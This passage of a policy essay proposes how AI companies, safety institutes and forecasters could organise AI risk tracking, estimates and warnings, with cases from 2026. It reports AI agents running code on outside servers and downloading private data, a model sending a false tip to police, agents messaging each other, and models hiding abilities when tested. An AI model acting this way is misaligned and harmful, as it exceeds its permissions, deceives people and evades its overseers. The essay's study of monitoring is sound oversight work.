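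It is unclear whether the police tip counts as "deception", which IST defines as creating false beliefs. The model claimed to remember something it had never seen, but it had been told to make up tasks, and no officer read the tip, so the tip created no false belief. An analyst could reasonably find one indicator or none.

The intrusion best fits Level 4, since agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of its code. The tip best fits Level 2. IST assigned Level 2 to the summer's incidents in August, after the intrusion, but OpenAI's repeated observations in May and June had already met one criterion for that level.

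### Anthropic's alarm about Mythos Preview

Anthropic found a dangerous ability in Claude Mythos Preview before releasing the model widely, and acted on its own judgement. On 7 April it announced the model and limited access to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws in their software before attackers had anything similar. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* urged policymakers to treat the model, and the trend behind it, as a national security risk that called for urgent action.

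Outside tests partly supported the alarm. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the UK AI Security Institute found that the model was more capable than earlier ones, especially in simulated multi-stage attacks, though AI hacking was already improving quickly. But the journalist Tom Quinn reported that the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

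On 11 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Epoch AI, the research group behind the capabilities index, reviewed all the public evidence it could find. Its review, *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, separates discovering a flaw in software from turning a known flaw into a working attack, two skills that the public discussion often conflated. Epoch found a large and real jump in turning known flaws into attacks, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the gain in discovery was unclear.

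Project Glasswing had led to a surge in newly reported flaws, but spending on the search had surged too, so the increase alone doesn't show that the new model was better at finding them. If, hypothetically, defenders spent ten times as much as before and found five times as many flaws, each flaw would cost twice as much to find, and the new model might be no better than the old one. To separate the effect of a better model from that of more spending, Epoch would have needed to see different models search the same software on the same budget.

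Sceptics also pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests, and that GPT-5.5's release caused no catastrophe. This is a better objection than the absence of disasters involving Mythos, because restricting access to Mythos was meant to prevent those. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, who had helped to raise the alarm, became less certain. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, he put the chance that Mythos's capabilities had been overstated at 50%.

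Much of this argument is about whether Mythos was ahead of the trend, which is a question for tracking. The decision to restrict it depended instead on whether attackers with the model could do serious damage before defenders had repaired their systems. A model exactly on trend can still be the first to make this possible. Mowshowitz took roughly this view in *Claude Mythos #3*, arguing that the model did not break the trend once its greater size was taken into account, but that hacking ability had become dangerous enough to make Glasswing necessary.

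The restriction was probably justified on the evidence available in April. It delayed wide access while still letting defenders use the model, and Anthropic released a model of the same class with safeguards in June. If the alarm was exaggerated, the main harm was two months of lost use and perhaps some lost trust. Epoch's finding on working attacks makes it more plausible that the alarm was accurate and that the restriction gave defenders a head start, but nobody can tell how many attacks it prevented.

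Separating tracking, estimates and warnings would probably not have changed the decision, because the people who judged the danger worked for the company that could withhold the model. But it could have changed how much outsiders believed the warning. Anthropic measured the ability, interpreted the results, issued the warning and gained publicity from it. An independent estimate on the day of the announcement, with separate findings on discovery and attack, would have given governments a better basis for deciding how urgently to respond. Instead, they waited nine weeks for Epoch's review.

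### The official notices on hacking and encryption

Two governments publicly warned about AI and computer security within nine days. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said attacks by people using AI had risen markedly since September (CyberScoop, November 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) called for faster upgrades to encryption, the mathematical methods that keep messages and stored data secret.

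| | UK notice | NSA notice |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | Faster, cheaper and more persistent versions of familiar attacks | AI companies' discoveries that weaken "some" encryption systems |
| Audience | Any organisation with a computer network | Owners, operators and suppliers of classified and military networks |
| Deadline | The attacks were already under way | "Immediately", alongside earlier deadlines of 2030, 2031 and 2035 |
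| Action | Ordinary good security practice | List vulnerable encryption methods, remove unapproved ones and move to stronger standards |

The British centre described the danger clearly and thought good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. But its advice applied to everybody, so it gave no particular official a new decision to make. The notice was closer to tracking with advice attached than to an urgent warning. A separate warning could have gone to the organisations most exposed, such as hospitals with old software. However, there is no public evidence on who changed their defences after the notice, or whether a more specific message would have persuaded others.

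The NSA named its audience and the action more precisely, but was vague about the danger. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the agency did not identify the AI companies or the vulnerable algorithms, or say whether the private disclosures went beyond what was already public. It had a good reason not to name the algorithms, since doing so would tell attackers where to look. The audience also became less clear as the news spread. *AI's Math Breakthroughs Knock on Encryption's Door* (Parekh, 2026) quotes The Wall Street Journal as saying that the NSA was urging businesses as well as government agencies to upgrade.

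The timing may have confused readers even more. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds: AI firms disclosed 'recent discoveries' on cryptography*, reported that the NSA and two other agencies issued a joint statement on the same day, saying that the discoveries did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". Yet the NSA wanted its own audience to speed up immediately. Both can be right, because the NSA also said that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to read later. An upgrade is already late if:

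Years a secret must last + years to upgrade > years until someone can break the encryption

A threat that is years away can require work today. As an invented example, suppose secrets must last ten years, the upgrade takes four, and an adversary will be able to break the old encryption in twelve. Ten plus four is two more than twelve, so the adversary will be able to read messages sent in the last two years of the upgrade before their ten years are up.

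The NSA's readers could supply the first two numbers themselves, but they needed an estimate of the third, which the reported notices didn't include. Even a broad range, such as "a 10 to 30 per cent chance within five years", would have helped an official decide which systems to upgrade first. The dates of 2030, 2031 and 2035 come from a June executive order, so they could not reflect later discoveries.

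Two days before the notice, Anthropic announced that unreleased Claude models had found a new theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two of the newer standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Independent cryptographers replied that it would need far more computing power than existing attacks, which are already impractical. Anthropic agreed that there was no practical danger today but said the results lowered its long-term confidence in that kind of mathematics. The NSA still told organisations to move to the new standards. It also advised them to build systems that let them easily replace one encryption method with another, which is sensible if nobody is sure how long any method will last.

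The NSA case already separated some of these functions. Companies made the discoveries and reported them privately, and the agencies described the overall threat and called for action in separate documents. An estimate of the remaining time would have improved the warning, but it is too early to say whether anyone would have upgraded sooner as a result. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the agencies reacted quickly, because the press reports give no date for the companies' private disclosures.

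## How could companies, safety institutes and forecasters divide the work?

AI companies, safety institutes and forecasting groups can borrow methods from intelligence agencies, but they probably need to spend more of their time than intelligence staff do looking for behaviour that is not on any list of indicators. Intelligence warning staff mostly watch foreign powers that may be planning an attack, and they draw up their lists on the assumption that such a power will have to prepare. A fault that develops while a company trains a model may have no plan behind it, so nobody can list the steps in advance. However, criminals who misuse models do make plans, and a model that recognises a test may hide what it can do.

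AI testers also have an advantage over the Israeli analysts of 1973, who could not rerun the first week of October to see how often it ended in war. If a model does something alarming in one of twenty runs, testers can run it another thousand times overnight and learn whether the true rate is closer to 1 per cent or 10. So whoever is responsible for AI warnings needs the authority to order tests as well as direct access to the director.

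An AI company monitors its own product, unlike an intelligence agency monitoring a foreign army. The company has the best evidence and can act on it within minutes, but every precaution may delay its sales.

Many monitoring teams are also tiny. Keeping one person at a desk day and night takes 168 hours a week, which is more than four full-time jobs even before holidays. A team of five can't do that, but its members can take turns being on call.

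### Three designs

| Design | Staff | Documents and thresholds | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate teams | Different people track, estimate and warn | Separate | Daily work can't take over the other two jobs | Needs many people, and each team may hold only part of the evidence |
| One team, separate messages | The same people do all three jobs | Separate | Cheap, and everyone sees the same evidence | People have to question their own published views |
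| Small warning cell | Most people track and estimate, while two or three only look for danger and deliver warnings | Separate | Protects some people's time without splitting the whole staff | The cell can lose touch with the specialists or run out of influence |

All three designs separate the documents and the thresholds, so the choice between them is about how to assign staff. The record of intelligence offices doesn't show which arrangement gives better warnings, but it supports protecting some people from daily deadlines. Separate teams are probably too expensive for anyone except the largest companies.

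### How the Weather Service separates its messages

The US National Weather Service shows how one office can do all three jobs. For tracking, its office in Burlington, Vermont, lists a roundup of routine hourly observations among its products. The Service tells residents of Washington and Idaho that, on days when storms are possible, a national centre assesses the risk several hours before sunrise. Local offices then publish a "hazardous weather outlook" early in the day and update it as needed. Watches and warnings may follow hours or days later.

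The definitions below come from the National Weather Service's *Watch, Warning, and Advisory Definitions* and, for warnings, Binghamton University's *National Weather Service (NWS) Alerts*. The AI examples are invented.

| Message | When forecasters send it | AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook | A hazard may develop, and there is considerable time to prepare | A monthly estimate of the chance of an AI-assisted blackout |
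| Watch | The risk has increased significantly, but it is uncertain whether, where or when the hazard will occur | A message telling power companies to bring forward their security work |
| Warning | The hazard is happening, imminent or likely | A call tonight asking a company to delay tomorrow's launch |

The weather service separates its staff only slightly. The national centre issues the watches for tornadoes and severe thunderstorms, but local offices issue both the tornado warnings and the daily outlook, so residents get different kinds of message from the same forecasters.

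Warning thresholds vary with the hazard. A National Weather Service guide to flood and river messages sets the threshold for warnings and advisories at more than 80 per cent confidence. Tornado warnings can't meet that standard, since about three-quarters of them are false alarms. A lower threshold is reasonable for tornadoes because going down to the basement takes little effort and waiting for certainty could be fatal. An AI institute's thresholds should likewise depend on what it is asking people to do.

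The National Weather Service has also learned that it can have too many kinds of message. Its *Hazard Simplification* proposal reported that people often confused an "advisory", which concerns a less serious event that is happening or about to happen, with a "watch". The service therefore decided to replace "advisory" in most headlines with a plain-language description of the hazard. That would leave "watch" and "warning" as the two main terms, which a service web page explains as "the hazard is either possible or happening". The service set 2026 as the earliest date for the change and kept its criteria for watches and warnings. An AI institute could start with the same two terms and avoid a five-level scale that analysts interpret differently.

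The Weather Service shows that one staff can send clearly different messages, but it doesn't show that the same staff will notice when its basic assumptions are wrong. Weather forecasters get frequent practice and soon find out whether they were right. They also rarely have to abandon a theory that their office has defended for years, as Israel's analysts had to in 1973.

### Companies: a warning officer who can go over managers' heads

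AI companies already have some thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published policies, and every policy in METR's original 2024 study used capability thresholds. These thresholds help companies choose safeguards, but they are less useful to an on-call engineer who sees agents leaving each other messages, as OpenAI's responders did before the Hugging Face break-in.

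A large company should have a small warning cell, mainly to protect warnings from commercial pressure. Its head, the warning officer, should not report to anyone whose bonus depends on a launch. The officer should be able to pause a test immediately, and to call a named board member if managers refuse to delay a release. If the board doesn't respond before the last moment when a delay would help, the officer should be free to call the regulator. Whistleblower protections are a useful backup, but an employee shouldn't have to become a whistleblower to do the job. The board should have to approve any decision to dismiss the officer.

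The officer needs to see test results, logs and reports of odd behaviour from every team, which creates a security problem. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes the same problem for auditors. Better access to technical information makes an audit more reliable but increases the risk of leaks. In-house auditors reduce that risk but may be less independent than outsiders. Frequent audits also slow down the development and safety teams.

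These trade-offs suggest giving the daily warning job to an employee with full access and letting outsiders check the arrangement once or twice a year. The outsiders could pick ten old alerts and trace who saw each one, how long a decision took and whether anyone had asked the employee to soften the wording. They would need to see only those ten cases, which would limit the security risk.

Lawyers may resist keeping such detailed records. Linford (2026) reported in *California takes OpenAI's AI agent testing to court* that California sued OpenAI in November over 80 loss-of-control incidents, including the Hugging Face intrusion. A written warning that managers ignored could be powerful evidence in a case like this, so a company might prefer its staff to give warnings orally. Regulators could reduce the temptation by treating a prompt, complete report as a reason for leniency.

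### Safety institutes: private evidence and no power to stop a launch

A safety institute doesn't sell the models it tests, and AISI argues that state evaluators are uniquely able to bring national security information into their tests. Its early work focused on systems likely to match or surpass the most capable ones available. That leaves few enough models for a small staff to know well.

An institute that depends on companies to share their models voluntarily has a different conflict of interest. If its warning embarrasses a company, the company may not share its next model, so the institute has a reason to keep quiet. The person who negotiates access should therefore not decide whether to warn. This may be the most useful way for an institute to divide duties among its staff, and it doesn't require hiring anyone.

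The institute also has to agree with the company in advance on whom it may warn. A confidentiality agreement could list a few officials, such as the one responsible for the electricity grid, whom the institute can call without the company's permission. Otherwise, lawyers will have to settle the question during an emergency, before the institute can warn anyone. A public warning can come later and leave out details that would help an attacker.

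Because the institute can't order a delay, it has to warn both the company and someone with influence over it. It should ask each recipient for a specific step within their power. A minister who can't stop a launch may still be able to call the company's chief executive or tell grid operators to disconnect remote access overnight.

### Forecasters: Sentinel's two teams

Sentinel, a small forecasting organisation that watches for global catastrophes, originally had separate staff for forecasting and response. Under the plan in Sempere and Sur's *Sentinel Funding Memo* (2024), four forecasters would follow events and estimate the chance that those events would lead to disaster. If they judged the risk high enough, they would alert a reserve team of ten, and Sentinel would then tell the public.

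Some people advised Sentinel to concentrate on forecasting and leave the response to others. Its founders, Nuño Sempere and Rai Sur, replied that a connected team would act faster, that even a day could matter, and that the team could recruit people with the right skills as particular risks grew. Sentinel's *Emergency response team* page says that reservists would practise in quiet periods and drop their other projects in an emergency. It gives the example of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which a related forecasting team foresaw about two weeks ahead. Reservists could have used that time to help people leave Ukraine before conscription began.

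The forecasting half of the 2024 plan lasted better than the emergency response half. The plan's smallest budget gave each half $50,000 a year. Sur and Sempere (2025), in *Sentinel*, wrote that they had given emergency response less priority because they were short of money. They had five part-time forecasters and spent about $300,000 a year in total. An alert system, a head of emergency response, three drills and a fund for rapid action would have cost another $425,000. In 2026 Sentinel still described the emergency team as "somewhat inactive" and was considering hiring someone to lead it.

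Sentinel's weekly brief now combines news tracking, risk estimates and an overall status. On 20 April 2026, Sempere (2026) reported a 14 per cent chance of a cyberattack causing more than $15 billion of damage within a year, with individual forecasts from 5 to 25 per cent. This estimate is good by the standards of most writing about AI risk because it gives a number, a range, a deadline and a level of damage. A yellow symbol in the brief's title shows the overall status, but the same issue also covered a seized Iranian ship, a possible oil shortage and US elections, so the colour alone doesn't show which danger deserves attention or who should act.

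Sentinel also lacks inside information. It reads news reports and posts on X and Reddit, which would not have revealed the messages between OpenAI's agents in May. Outside forecasters can react to a public incident within hours and estimate what might follow, but they will usually learn about a new model's private test results later than the company and the institute.

A group this small should keep one team but send separate messages. It can add a list of people who have agreed in advance to take urgent calls, including someone at each major company and safety institute. Sur and Sempere's proposed alert system would do part of this by letting people and organisations sign up for texts or calls and recording what volunteers could do in a crisis. It would cost $130,000 to build and run for a year, much less than a standing response team. However, its subscribers might not include anyone who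 can stop a launch.

### Silos, cost, repeated alarms and advocacy

Dividing the work can hide evidence from the people who need it, as happened at Pearl Harbor and at OpenAI in July 2026. The remedy is a shared log that trackers, estimators and the warning team can all read. Some entries will be too sensitive to share with everyone, but the warning team should have access to all of them and should tell trackers what it is looking for.

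A two-person cell would take up 5 per cent of the staff at an institute of forty. Suppose it costs £400,000 a year. In the earlier invented example, each faulty model that the alarm caught saved about £18.5 million after subtracting the cost of all the false alarms. At that rate, the cell would pay for itself if, once every 46 years, it caught a faulty model that everyone else had missed. The case is much weaker for a group of five, where two people would be 40 per cent of the staff.

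Warning staff may keep finding dangers because their jobs depend on it. An institute can limit this by setting no quota for alerts, rotating people through the warning cell and scoring every alert. The score also has to count dangers the cell missed. If it counts only false alarms, staff can score well most safely by issuing no alerts, which is already tempting in an organisation that depends on companies' goodwill.

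The objection about advocacy is harder to answer, because a warning is meant to influence someone. One of the seven principles in Proctor's study is that warning seeks to persuade decision-makers, and he describes explicit warning as the work of "heralds and advocates". Sur and Sempere also say openly that they want to stake Sentinel's reputation to "spur action". But readers who think a sender wants a particular policy may suspect that the sender chose the probability to support it.

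The sender of a warning can press an official to decide by nine o'clock without campaigning for one answer. The message can set out two or three options, with the cost and likely benefit of each, and use the same probability as the institute's current estimate. Warning staff should leave public campaigns for new laws to others. They should also disclose outside roles, as Sentinel does for a forecaster who works on policy at ControlAI, a non-profit that seeks to reduce AI risks. Sur and Sempere say that about half their forecasters lean left and half lean right, which they think makes their warnings more credible to readers on both sides. They offer no test of this, but the precaution takes little effort.

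### How much of the tracking could AI do?

AI could do most of the routine reading. Sentinel uses language models to sort millions of news items a week before its forecasters look at what remains. Sur and Sempere estimated that a shallow search of one Reddit community cost about 50 cents, so searching the 100,000 communities they wanted to cover just once would cost about $50,000. But they found that a cheap model could do the first sort and leave only promising material for an expensive one.

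The most detailed study of this division of labour is about wars and political crises. For *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025) reviewed research and interviewed officials, academics and technology firms in Britain and the United States. They found AI especially promising for tracking indicators with more data and for working out what might happen immediately after a shock. They compare this to mapping dry wood and predicting the path of a forest fire without knowing when it will start.

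They concluded that no AI system could reliably predict geopolitical crises. Part of their doubt now looks dated, since AI systems have roughly matched the best human forecasters on short-term questions. But they also doubted it because crises are rare and the records of them are thin. That reason still applies, and AI catastrophes are even rarer. Most datasets they found had only dozens of examples, while a good general model of conflict might need tens of thousands.

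Balakrishnan and colleagues recommend using several models, comparing their outputs and treating the results as data for an analyst rather than as finished intelligence. People would still check the information and where it came from. Building the data could take 40 to 300 people and $10 million to $60 million a year. An AI company could build it for much less because its agents already leave digital logs.

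Those logs make automated tracking easier, but someone still has to decide what to search for. For example, Anthropic's search of its transcripts found serious break-ins but not the false tip to the Philadelphia police. A second model with a vaguer instruction, such as "find anything an outsider would complain about", might have found the tip. That model should come from a different developer where possible, so that a fault in one company's training is less likely to affect both the agent and its monitor.

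Balakrishnan and colleagues also suggest testing a system on past surprises, using only what analysts knew at the time. This is difficult with language models because their training data includes accounts of surprises such as Pearl Harbor and their outcomes. An AI company could use recent private incidents instead. For example, it could mix the agents' messages from May 2026 with a month of ordinary logs, give them to a model trained before the incident became public, and count how many false leads the model produced along with the real one.

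People should spend the time they save on judgement and communication. A 2026 National Weather Service briefing describes a change in this direction, with forecasters checking and adjusting forecasts, then concentrating on explaining the range of possibilities as well as the most likely outcome. An AI monitor could likewise prepare the weekly log and even draft a warning, but a person should decide whether to call a minister. Software should act without waiting for a person only when it can use a pause that causes little disruption and is easy to reverse. For example, if a test agent starts attacking an outside system at night, software should stop the agent first and then wake someone.

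### Sample rules for one institute

Suppose an institute has forty staff, two of whom form a warning cell. One is permanent, and the other is a specialist on loan for six months. Six trained people, including both members of the cell, take turns as duty officer for a week at a time.

| Document | Writer | When | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | Testers and trackers, with AI help | Within one working day of a result or incident | What happened, to which model, under what conditions |
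| Estimate | Three forecasters and a subject specialist | Monthly, and within two days of any result on a list of those that would change it most | Probability, range, confidence, period and likely damage |
| Watch | Warning cell | When the general danger has grown | What changed, who should prepare, by what date, and when the watch ends |
| Warning | Duty officer | By phone at once, then in writing within an hour | The danger, its probability and damage, the options, and the last time to act |

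Balakrishnan and colleagues point out that officials who hear about a danger early may decide it can wait, so the watch needs a date for action.

The cell must issue a watch if testers observe a listed indicator, or if a forecast of serious harm doubles within three months. The duty officer must issue a warning in any of these cases:

- A model has acted on an outsider's system, or sent false information to an emergency service, without permission.
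- A tester has got past a safeguard against serious harm, and the model is public or due for release within a week.
- The estimated probability has passed the threshold agreed for a particular step, such as delaying a launch.

The procedure for a warning is the same each time:

1. Whoever finds the problem calls the duty officer, without asking a manager first.
2. The duty officer has one hour to show that the alarm is false. If the officer can't, the warning goes out.
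3. The officer calls the company and the responsible official. If either doesn't answer within fifteen minutes, the officer calls a named deputy.
4. If there is no current estimate, the officer gives a rough one, labels it as provisional and asks the forecasters to replace it within two days.
5. The director can add a disagreement to the warning but can't stop it.
6. Every six months, an outside reviewer counts the useful warnings, false alarms and missed dangers, and recommends changes to the thresholds.

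In the invented blackout case, the summer model's test result would have led to a watch. If the tester found the faulty safeguard at three on Thursday afternoon, the duty officer would have until four to show that the tester was wrong. The company and the energy official would get calls soon afterwards and a written warning by about five, sixteen hours before the launch.

These rules would have worked less well for the Philadelphia tip, because they apply only once somebody has found the problem.

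The numbers in the rules are guesses, so the institute should test them on its own log from the previous year before adopting them. If the rules would have produced a warning every week, officials would soon start ignoring the warnings, so the institute should raise the thresholds or narrow the list. If they would have produced none, it should check whether the year was really quiet or whether events were missing from the log.
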